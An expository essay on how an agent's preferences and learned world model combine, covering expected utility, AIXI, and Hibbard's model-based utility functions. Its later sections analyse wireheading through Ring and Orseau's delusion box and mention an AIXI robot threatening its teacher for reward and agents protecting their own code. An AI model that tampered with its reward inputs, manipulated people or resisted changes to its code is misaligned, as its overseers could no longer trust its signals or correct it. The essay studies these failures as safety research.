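# How an agent's preferences and its learned world model fit together

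## Preferences, world models and how they combine into action

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a person, a rat in a maze, a chess program or a robot. An agent that pursues goals chooses its actions by combining a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better, with a world model, which is whatever in the agent predicts how the world is and how it will change under each action. Someone going for a walk with a perfect weather forecast has no reason to pack an umbrella unless she minds getting wet, and if she does mind, she still needs some idea of the weather to decide whether to pack one.

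Philosophers usually call an agent's preferences its desires and its world model its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard view that beliefs and desires completely determine what an agent chooses on any given occasion, although some philosophers dispute this.

An agent's preferences and world model fit together easily when its world is simple enough. The programmer of a chess engine knows every kind of event that can happen on a board, so she can list the possible outcomes and mark checkmate as the good one. Specifying a goal is harder for a general-purpose agent that learns its world model from data, because someone has to state the goal without knowing in advance what terms the model will use to describe the world. Researchers have dealt with this problem in quite different ways in theoretical mathematical agents, game-playing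 programs and theories of animal brains. Most of their shared vocabulary comes from decision theory.

### From a ranking to a number

A preference ordering, in the technical sense, is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.

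Completeness is more doubtful than transitivity as a demand on rational people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two more people in the world learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and it is far from clear that everyone must have a view on how these compare. A well-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent is happy to swap A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C. It will trade its A for B, trade its B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. It now has what it started with, minus the money, and the cycle can repeat.

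With finitely many options, we can turn such an ordering into numbers by giving better options higher ones. This gives an ordinal utility function, in which only the order of the numbers is meaningful. That is enough for an agent that knows exactly what each action leads to, since it takes the action with the best outcome.

A ranking of outcomes is no longer enough once the agent is unsure which outcome an action will produce. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the 5 is relabeled as 10, the ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second gamble looks better. *Values*, an introductory note on how agents represent what they want, gives a simpler example in which going left changes nothing and going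 right leads to something good or something bad. To choose, the agent needs to know how much better than neutral the good outcome is and how much worse the bad one is, not just their order.

Preferences alone can show how much more someone values one outcome than another, if they include preferences among lotteries. Frank Ramsey proposed this method in 1926, as did John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose someone ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam lowest, then Bangkok, then Cardiff. Offer her a ticket that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until she is indifferent between the ticket and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If she is indifferent when the probability of Cardiff is 0.75, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up her scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75, and with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff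 at 5, it gets 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature, but the relative distances between outcomes are not.

This only works if her preferences among lotteries are consistent, and von Neumann and Morgenstern stated the conditions for this. Besides completeness and transitivity, they required Continuity and Independence. Continuity means that if A is worst, C is best and B lies between, then some mixture of A and C is as good as B, so no outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery with some chance of B is at least as good as the same lottery with A in B's place. They proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries meet these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function, unique apart from its zero and unit, such that the agent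 always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, has since verified both the existence and the uniqueness of the function in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

The mathematics doesn't settle whether anyone has to obey the four conditions, and the economist Maurice Allais found in the early 1950s that people easily break one of them, Independence. In a version of his example with a hundred numbered tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. When the same people choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, they take the $2,500. No utility function fits both choices. Preferring the certain $2,400 requires 0.34·u(2400) to be greater than 0.33·u(2500) + 0.01·u(0), and preferring the $2,500 gamble in the second choice requires it to be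 smaller. The two choices differ only in what the same 66 tickets pay whichever option the person takes, which is $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second.

Philosophers still argue about this case because many who look at it find Independence convincing in the abstract but also find the people in the example sensible. The dispute matters less for an artificial agent than it might seem, because a designer can build the machine to maximize an expected number, so that it meets the conditions by construction. She must still decide what to assign the numbers to.

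### Expected utility, and what happens when one part changes

Lotteries come with their probabilities printed on the ticket. Most real choices do not, and here the world model enters: the agent itself has to supply the probability of each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*, P(o|a) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*. The agent takes the action with the highest total. P is the world model's contribution and U is the contribution of the preferences.

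Suppose Anna is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. The numbers in this example come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Being dry with her hands free is worth 10 to her, being dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, and being wet is worth 0. In her model, the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella gets her 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

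Ben has the same model of the weather as Anna but a different utility function. He ranks the three outcomes in the same order as she does, with utilities of 8, 4 and 2. Taking the umbrella is worth 4 to him, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so he leaves it. Compared with Anna, he minds the rain less relative to how much he minds the umbrella.

If Anna has her own utilities back but a different model, in which the chance of rain is 0.3, taking the umbrella is still worth 5. The value of leaving it rises to 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she leaves it too.

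| | Chance of rain 0.6 | Chance of rain 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna (10, 5, 0) | take 5, leave 4: **takes it** | take 5, leave 7: **leaves it** |
| Ben (8, 4, 2) | take 4, leave 4.4: **leaves it** | take 4, leave 6.2: **leaves it** |

A little algebra shows that Anna takes the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half, and Ben only when it is above two thirds.

A model's predictions about the effects of actions can also change. Suppose the probability of rain is still 0.6, but Anna learns that half of all rainstorms here come with wind that wrecks umbrellas. If she takes an umbrella, she now has a 0.3 probability of getting wet. The expected utility of taking it falls from 5 to 3.5, so she leaves it at home.

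Leonard Savage formalised this division of labour in 1954. His theory distinguishes outcomes, the good and bad things that matter to the agent, from states, the features of the world that it cannot control and is unsure about. The agent has desires about outcomes and beliefs about states. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts meet his conditions, the agent can be represented by a single probability function over states and a utility function over outcomes. In other versions of the theory, the preferences do not determine a single probability function (Steele and Stefánsson 2025, *Notes to Decision Theory*).

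The clean split depends partly on the theorem's conditions. One condition is that knowing which state is actual never changes how the agent ranks outcomes. Cold drinks seem to violate it, since they are much more welcome in July than in January. The usual fix is to treat "cold drink on a hot day" and "cold drink on a freezing day" as separate outcomes. The theorem then still applies, but the description of each outcome has to include everything the agent's preferences depend on.

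### How an agent comes by a world model

The idea of an internal model goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their heads and can try out actions on them before acting. The survey *World Models* (2026) similarly defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on the agent's actions.

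*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, starts from the standard formal setting, a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment is always in some state that the agent cannot see. When the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent receives an observation with only partial information about the new state. The agent therefore needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the environment might be in, and a way to update that belief after each observation.

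A learned model starts with raw input. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is 12,288 numbers, none of which stands for a cloud or an umbrella. A neural network passes these numbers through a stack of layers, each of which computes new quantities, called features, from those of the layer below. In networks trained on photographs, features near the bottom tend to respond to edges, which are short boundaries between light and dark. Features further up combine edges and respond to textures and to parts, such as a wheel or a handle, and features near the top combine parts and respond to whole objects. Training repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce some error, such as the error in predicting the next image, and the network comes to represent wheels if doing so reduces that error. Its designers choose the error and the architecture but not the features, and they often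 find out only afterwards what some of the features are.

Some of what an agent needs to know appears in no image, however well the network processes it. Whether it is going to rain during the walk is a latent variable: the agent has to infer it from what it can observe. The rule for doing so is Bayes' rule. Say Anna's model gives rain a probability of 0.3, and she looks out and sees a dark sky. According to her model, the sky is dark before 80 per cent of rainy walks and before 20 per cent of dry ones. Then

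P(rain | dark sky) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

Before she looked at the sky, Anna was going to leave the umbrella at home. She now puts the chance of rain at 0.63, which is above her tipping point of one half, so she takes it. Ben has the same model, sees the same sky and also arrives at 0.63, but he still leaves his umbrella at home because his tipping point is two thirds.

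An agent that acts over time alternates this step with prediction. It uses its model to project its belief forward under the action it has just taken, then corrects the projection with the new observation. Engineers call this procedure Bayesian filtering. In a model with thousands of latent variables, the exact sums are too large to compute, so learned systems approximate them, typically with a network that maps observations directly to probable values of the latent variables.

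Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) presents a small agent in which all these pieces are easy to see, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still uses it as the most transparent example of its kind. Ha and Schmidhuber also describe the agent in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). A vision component compresses each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, the latent code. A memory component, which is a recurrent network, takes the current code, the action and its own running summary of the past, and predicts a probability distribution over the next code. A controller picks the action from the code and the summary. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts separately: the vision component to reconstruct the frames, the memory to predict the next code, and the controller to score well. They limited the controller to a single linear function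 so that nearly all of the agent's complexity is in the world model.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the agent with being the first to cross the accepted threshold for solving a car-racing benchmark. On a task in the shooting game Doom, a controller trained entirely inside the memory's predictions played the real game without further training. The agent's goal enters through the controller, the only component that receives the score. The controller never receives pixels, so it cannot take into account anything the vision component leaves out of the code.

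This controller is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. It used the world model during training and does not look ahead when it acts. Other agents plan at the moment of decision, using the model to simulate candidate courses of action and picking the one whose predicted outcomes score best. If someone changes the goal, a planner can score the same simulated futures by the new standard straight away, whereas a policy needs more training because it learned to act by the old one. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the world model from the agent in the same way decision theorists do. The world model predicts the next state from a state and an action, and the agent selects the action, given an objective and its observations.

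Planning takes a lot of computation. With four possible moves at each step, there are over a million sequences of ten moves, and most practical systems avoid checking them all. A common shortcut is to stop the simulation early and estimate how good the resulting situation is.

### Reward, value and utility

That estimate is usually called a value, a term people confuse with reward and utility.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error, a reward is a number the agent receives at each time step. For example, a delivery robot might get a reward of 1 when it sets a parcel down at the right door and 0 at every other time step.

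Value is a forecast of reward. The value of a state is the expected sum of the rewards that will follow from it, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

If γ is 0.9 and a robot is certain to deliver its parcel on the third step from now, its current state has a value of 0.9² = 0.81, though its immediate reward is zero. If the last stretch of path ices over, so that half the time the robot falls and never delivers, the value of that state drops to about 0.41. The reward rule is unchanged, but the value falls because it depends on how likely outcomes are as well as how good they are. In the umbrella example, values correspond to the totals of 5 and 4, not to the utilities used to calculate them. An agent that stores only values has no separate list of preferences to consult when its world changes.

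Utility depends on the outcome itself. If a faulty scanner at the door registers a parcel that is still in the robot's hold, the reward is 1, but the utility is 0 under a utility function that counts parcels on doorsteps. A designer can define utility as the sum of the rewards, which makes maximizing expected utility the same as maximizing value, but this is a choice about the goal, and it defines the goal by what the scanner registers.

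During training, reward also strengthens or weakens the tendencies that led to it. This can happen without the agent ever representing reward, let alone wanting it. Whether a trained system ends up pursuing its reward, what its designers meant the reward to stand for, or something else depends on the system and doesn't follow from the definition of reward.

### Any goal, with any degree of intelligence?

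P and U are separate factors in the formula for expected utility, so either can be replaced without changing the other, as the umbrella table shows. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) extended this idea to minds in general with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An enormously capable machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate ever more digits of pi.

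Bostrom gives several reasons why a highly intelligent machine might keep counting sand, despite the common objection that it would notice the task is pointless. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, no discovery could by itself make the machine stop counting. Even if Hume was wrong, Bostrom's thesis would hold if an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce, or if it could be highly intelligent without acquiring those motivating beliefs.

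Bostrom also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain that will come on a future Tuesday. This preference may well be irrational, but the man can still be excellent at planning. These replies seem to work, but they rely on a narrow notion of intelligence, by which Bostrom means only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The thesis is also only about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not make it easy to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal.

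He adds some caveats. A very simple system might lack the memory for a very complicated goal. An intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid, and can alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. And for an agent to have a goal at all, the goal may have to be functionally integrated with how the agent makes decisions.

In the expected utility formula Σ P(o|a) · U(o), the world model P and the utility function U are separate, but both are defined over the same outcomes *o*. An agent therefore cannot plan for one outcome rather than another if its model does not distinguish them. A chess engine, for example, has no states that represent beaches, so it cannot plan to count sand, however deeply it searches. A planner must be able to recognize its goal in its own predictions, whereas a reflex can serve an end that nothing in the organism represents, as when a young sunflower turns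 with the sun.

This is a weak objection to the orthogonality thesis, because one can always imagine a different agent whose model does contain sand. It is a real problem when somebody has one particular learned model and wants to give it a goal. *Values* states the general rule that an agent's values must ultimately be specified in terms of its world model, which is an enormously reduced picture of the world. The model leaves out some information, and what it can safely leave out depends on the agent's purpose.

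*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines a world model as a form of compression and counts viewpoint, lighting and texture among the irrelevant variation that a good one should discard. Whether these details are irrelevant depends on the agent's task, since a robot that moves boxes can reasonably discard them but one that lights a room for a painter needs them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about safety. A model that only has to predict reward may represent two histories identically even when they differ in a variable the agent needs to distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

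One way around the difficulty is to state the goal in terms of the agent's observations, the raw signals from its sensors, which it has from the start, whatever it learns later. *Values* accepts that this is consistent but finds it impoverished. Almost everything people want from a machine concerns things like parcels, patients or bridges rather than the machine's own sensor readings.

The problem may persist even as agents improve. A richer and more accurate model can usually represent more goals than a poor one, but not necessarily in the terms the designer used, because she writes the goal in the concepts she has and training produces whatever features reduce the error. In the most advanced of the three levels of capability that Chu and colleagues distinguish, the agent also revises its own model whenever its predictions fail, so a goal that fitted the model at first may not fit it later.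 Every agent that learns its world model therefore raises the question of what terms anyone can use to state its goal, since the model's own terms are learned only afterwards.

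## Goals defined on observations or on the inferred world: AIXI and Hibbard's agent

AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has a goal defined entirely in terms of its own inputs. Nobody could build AIXI, because it needs unlimited computation, but its one-line definition shows exactly where the goal enters. In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed an agent whose goal refers instead to the hidden states of a model it has learned. He wanted to remove the incentive that agents like AIXI have to tamper with their own inputs.

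### How AIXI predicts and plans

In each cycle of interaction with its environment, AIXI sends out an action and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. It assumes only that some computer program could generate the environment, and its world model consists of all such programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes every computable set of dynamics and every computable reward function as a hypothesis for AIXI.

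Each program *q* takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. Before it has any experience, AIXI gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff devised this scheme in the 1960s as a formal version of Occam's razor. AIXI removes a program from the mixture as soon as the program's output disagrees with the observations and rewards received so far.

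Suppose only three programs still fit the history, with lengths of 10, 11 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8:4:1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of about 0.62, 0.31 and 0.08. If the next observation contradicts the shortest program, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.8 and 0.2. AIXI is applying Bayes' rule as in the rain example, but to infinitely many programs instead of to rain and no rain.

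Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the action that AIXI takes in cycle *k* as

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over the programs that print exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…o_m r_m when given the actions a₁…a_m, so it measures how probable that sequence is. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until cycle *m*, the agent's last. The maxima and sums alternate because each later action can depend on what the agent has observed by then. Apart from this alternation, this is the expected utility formula with the mixture as P and the total reward as U.

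Whether AIXI behaves optimally depends on the standard of optimality. Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he said he expected AIXI to meet a stronger standard too, but he did not prove it. Researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this fails for some choices of the starting weights.

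AIXI is also uncomputable. A computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but it can't determine whether the guesses have settled yet. Hutter describes an approximation of AIXI that learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

### A goal that never needs translating

The bracket in AIXI's formula contains only rewards. One program in the mixture might track solid bodies moving through space, another might track fields, and a third might produce pixels by a method no human would recognize as physics, but all of them output a reward in every cycle. When new evidence shifts the weight from one program to another, AIXI can go on adding up rewards as before. Hutter remarks that any ontology AIXI has is implicit in its programs, and AIXI's goal never has to refer to that ontology.

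In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) describes defining goals on observations as one way to avoid the problem that arises when an agent adopts a model that lacks the things its goal refers to, such as atoms. The approach avoids this problem because the possible sequences of inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc still finds it unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that people want.

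The delivery robot with the faulty scanner already had this problem, and a more capable agent could cause such a fault itself. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI and rewarded partly for the state of its battery and partly by a human teacher. One behaviour he lists for study is that the robot might manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward. The robot's goal would not have changed, since reward counts the same whether the teacher is frightened or satisfied.

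### The delusion box

AIXI is defined as an agent outside its environment that can affect its inputs only by acting on the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses it as the model of such an agent, in contrast to one made of the same material as its surroundings. A real robot can also change its inputs by putting a hand over its own camera. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave agents like AIXI an equivalent power and asked which of them would use it.

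They split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment produces an observation, the box applies a function to it, and the agent receives the result. The agent writes the function as part of its action. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can program it to output anything, including a reward of 1, the maximum, on every step.

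The agent doesn't know in advance that there is a box. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let r be the average reward per step that it expects in the inner environment without using the box. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step provided the box exists, so

v(use) ≥ P.

If it leaves the box alone, it gets r when the box exists. When there is no box, it cannot get more than 1, so

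v(not use) ≤ r·P + (1 − P).

The agent is certain to use the box once the lower bound on using it exceeds the upper bound on leaving it alone:

P > r·P + 1 − P
P·(2 − r) > 1
P > 1/(2 − r).

For an agent that expects 0.8 per step from honest work, the threshold is 1/1.2, or about 0.83. It is about 0.67 for an agent that expects 0.5, and about 0.95 for one that expects 0.95. An agent that does well honestly therefore needs to be more confident that the box exists, but it doesn't need to be certain unless its honest reward is at the maximum. The agent may well switch at a lower confidence, because these thresholds assume that trying to use a box that isn't there yields no reward and that honest work yields the maximum if there is no box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to exceed the threshold.

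This behaviour is called wireheading, after laboratory rats that neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. According to *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Hutter thought AIXI would probably not hack its reward system. He compared doing so to taking drugs, and reasoned that an early death would leave the agent with little reward in the long run. This reason applies only if the hack is dangerous. Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code the environment can alter. They argue that, under reasonable conditions, the optimal reward-maximizing agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its own code. It can still use the delusion box, but it also has a reason to protect whatever keeps its reward at the maximum.

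The problem also arises for agents that don't maximize reward. Ring and Orseau describe a goal-seeking agent that gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, with earlier success worth more. Suppose the box could display a convincing success in three steps, while reaching the goal in the world would take ten. By their formula, the agent uses the box once it assigns the box a probability above 2^(3−10), which is less than one per cent. An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly will program the box to show something monotonous. Both agents have to replace what they see, whereas the reward-maximizer can change the reward and leave the camera image intact.

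The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, which scores well when its inputs rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It learns nothing about the inner environment from inputs it wrote itself, so it has no lasting use for the box. Ring and Orseau call most of these results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, and the claim about the knowledge-seeker applies only to a version that already knows the true environment. Still, the reasoning for the reward-maximizer is simple and hard to dispute. It does not depend on how AIXI weights its programs, so a better world model would not help and would only let the agent predict more reliably that the box works.

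### Scoring the whole history

The agent's designer could replace the rewards with a built-in utility function that the agent applies to its predictions. Dewey (2011) proposed such agents in *Learning What to Value* and called them observation-utility maximizers. Their formula replaces the bracketed sum of rewards in AIXI's formula with a function U of the whole interaction history. The agent therefore receives no reward signal that it could intercept. It evaluates an action by predicting the history that would follow and scoring that history with its current utility function.

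A history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations, so U can give a low score to a history that contains commands to a delusion box, even if the observations indicate success. But the designer would have to foresee every kind of tampering. An agent whose utility function depends only on observations can take the same shortcut as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker.

The class of observation-utility maximizers is also so wide that knowing an agent belongs to it doesn't help predict how the agent will behave. Dewey showed this by constructing, for any agent, a utility function U that is 1 for histories in which every action is the one that agent would have taken and 0 for all others. An agent that maximizes U does exactly what the original agent does.

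Dewey then proposed an agent that is unsure of its utility function. It has a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule that gives each a probability based on the history, and it weights their scores by those probabilities. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that such an agent does not wirehead in the usual sense because the rule linking histories to candidates is part of the agent's definition, so no physical tampering can change it. Someone still has to supply a rule that can extract what people want from a stream of inputs.

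For over a decade, researchers proposed alternative utility functions for AIXI without a general proof that an optimal course of action would exist. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) gave such a proof in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. It covers any continuous utility function over histories, which roughly means that events in the very distant future hardly affect the utility. AI alignment partly motivated their work. An agent driven by reward might seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose, so Wyeth and Hutter wanted a utility function that a user could specify separately.

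They show why a condition like this is needed with the example of a button that gives a reward only the first time the agent presses it. Pressing it at step *t* gives 1 − 1/t, with no discounting, so pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives a larger reward, but an agent that always waits gets nothing, so no policy is best.

A more awkward problem is that some of the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses print a few observations and then nothing more, and no algorithm can identify all of them beforehand. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise attributes this shortfall to interactions that may end after a finite time. With ordinary rewards, one can add up what the agent received before the end, but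 with a general utility function, someone has to decide how much a history that ends early is worth.

The missing probability is usually interpreted as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next, and they work out the consequences of assuming the worst possible continuation.

Whether a stop is read as death or as ignorance can change what an agent does, as one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples shows. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the interaction stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is then worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If a stop means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should take action 1. If a stop means ignorance, the agent assumes it will get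 the lowest possible reward from then on, which here is 1. Wyeth and Hutter note only that this raises the value of action 2. The value works out to 4/3, so the agent should take action 2. If the lowest possible reward were 0, both readings would give action 2 the same value.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a chance of death, and they say that their alternative does not in itself justify assuming the worst. They prove that a wide range of goals over histories is mathematically sound, but they do not show how to describe a parcel on a doorstep in terms of histories.

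### Defining utility on the inferred world

In *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), Alex Mennen suggested defining the utility function on the program that produces the agent's inputs instead of on the inputs themselves. He reasoned that the function should take this program and the agent's actions as its arguments because together they determine everything that happens. He was dissatisfied with instructions not to wirehead, because the agent would exploit any flaw in them. His change moves the total reward in AIXI's formula inside the sum over programs, where a utility that depends on the program *q* can replace it. But AIXI considers every program, and for each one somebody would have to specify which parts of its workings are the things people care about.

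Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, avoids part of this difficulty by having the agent settle on one model. His models are stochastic programs, which can include random steps, so a single program can describe a noisy world. After a history *h*, the agent adopts the most probable one:

q0 = arg max_q P(h|q) · ρ(q).

Here ρ(q) is the prior probability of *q*, which is again higher for shorter programs, and P(h|q) is the probability that *q* would produce the observations in *h*. For example, if a program prints 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, it produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

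The chosen model has internal states that the agent never sees, and Hibbard calls a history of these states *z*. The utility function scores *h* and *z* together, and because the agent cannot be certain of *z*, it takes an average:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z|h, q0) · u(h, z).

The value u(h) still depends only on the agent's history, as Dewey's U does, but it is now calculated through an inference about the world. The hidden history *z* is a set of latent variables, like the rain in the umbrella example. Anna wants to stay dry, and sticking a picture of a blue sky over the window would not help. It would also hide the evidence she uses to decide whether to take the umbrella. Hibbard's own example is his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He infers that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares how they actually are, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make his beliefs about them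 less accurate.

Nobody can state such a goal for an agent whose environment is completely unknown. Hibbard considers a case between that and chess, in which the designer knows that the world contains things such as people or factories but cannot program a full model of them. The designer instead writes a description of them, which might include text, pictures and sound recordings. The agent learns a model during a training period, and an algorithm then searches the model for the part that fits the description.

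### Three Boolean variables

Hibbard's first example is small enough to check by hand. The world consists of three variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. On every step they change as follows:

s_t = r_{t−1} xor v_{t−1} with probability 0.99, and the opposite with probability 0.01
r_t = s_{t−1}
v_t = r_{t−1}.

The operation "xor" gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent has one sensor that shows s and another that shows v, but none that shows r. It can also override both sensors to display whatever it chooses, which is Hibbard's version of the delusion box. On every step the agent makes a guess, and its utility is 1 if the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise.

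During training the agent has to discover that such a variable exists. As long as the random flips don't interfere, the two sensors usually run through a cycle of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they cannot track a seven-step cycle by themselves. When the agent overrides the sensors for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been anyway, so something other than the sensors must have tracked the cycle. To check that the data single out the right rules, Hibbard used a program to test 1,458 candidates of the simplest suitable form. Only the true rules and a version with the two inputs of the xor swapped reproduced the cycle. He argues that the agent is very likely to learn this model, but he doesn't claim certainty, since the random flips could by coincidence suggest a connection that isn't there.

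After training, the goal's description matches r in the learned model. The agent never sees r, but r always equals the value s had one step earlier, which the first sensor displayed. The agent therefore guesses correctly every time while it watches, and scores 1 per step.

Hibbard argues that it would do worse if it overrode its sensors, but he gives no figures. They follow from his equations by arithmetic:

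| Step since the agent blinded itself | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.9802 |
| 5 | 0.9706 |
| 6 | 0.9612 |

On the first blind step the agent still remembers the last value of s. On the second it has to predict a value of s that it did not see, and it is wrong if a random flip occurred, which happens one time in a hundred. By the fourth step its guess depends on two possible flips that it did not see. It is right if neither or both occurred, which has probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. With *k* possible unseen flips, the score is (1 + 0.98^k)/2. The score stays level on some steps, falls to about 0.66 after a hundred blind steps and approaches 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

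The loss is small at first, but the agent gains nothing to offset it, because changing what its sensors display cannot change r. The agent therefore does not use the override. A reward-maximizer in the same position that received its reward through a sensor would set that sensor to the maximum and leave it there.

In the second example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent does observe, so it is easier to confuse the world with the sensor. The variable s keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value. It can be sure of three predictions in four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 3.5/4 = 0.875. If it kept the sensor overridden, it would soon lose track of s and score 0.5. The utility function has to refer to s rather than the sensor reading, because the agent could perfectly predict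 a reading it had set itself. The learned model can distinguish the two because, after a brief override, the sensor shows the old value again, so s must have kept that value in the meantime.

### Where the remedy runs out

Hibbard says that he demonstrates his remedy by examples and does not prove it for a broad class of agents. The examples favour the remedy. In the first, none of the agent's actions affects the world, and overriding the sensors brings no benefit. Suppose that switching off the sensors also saved power, and that the utility function counted this as 0.02 per step. Switching them off for one isolated step lowers the agent's utility by 0.01 on the following step, so the agent would gain by doing this occasionally. This might be sensible, but it shows that the agent seeks accurate information only to the extent that it serves the agent's goal.

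That interest disappears in a deterministic world. If the probability of a flip in the first example were zero, an agent that had learned the model and knew the current state could predict r forever. Every blind step would score 1, and the agent would be indifferent between watching and not watching. Hibbard acknowledges that further observation has no extra value for such an agent once it has an accurate model. At the other extreme, if s were a fair coin toss on every step, the blind agent's score would drop to 0.5 on its second blind step. Most environments outside a computer are unpredictable enough to give an agent some reason to keep looking. The strength of that reason depends on the variable its goal refers to, and a variable that hardly ever changes needs only an occasional check.

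An agent that avoids self-delusion can still have false beliefs. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard notes that his method needs an accurate model, and that an agent without one will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

An agent might also rewrite its utility function into one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves that the agent won't do this if its discounting is constant, the environment can neither read nor write its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. This is because the agent judges any proposed change by the utility function it already has. The second condition rules out the situation that Ring and Orseau study in their agents with modifiable code, and no physical machine fully meets it.

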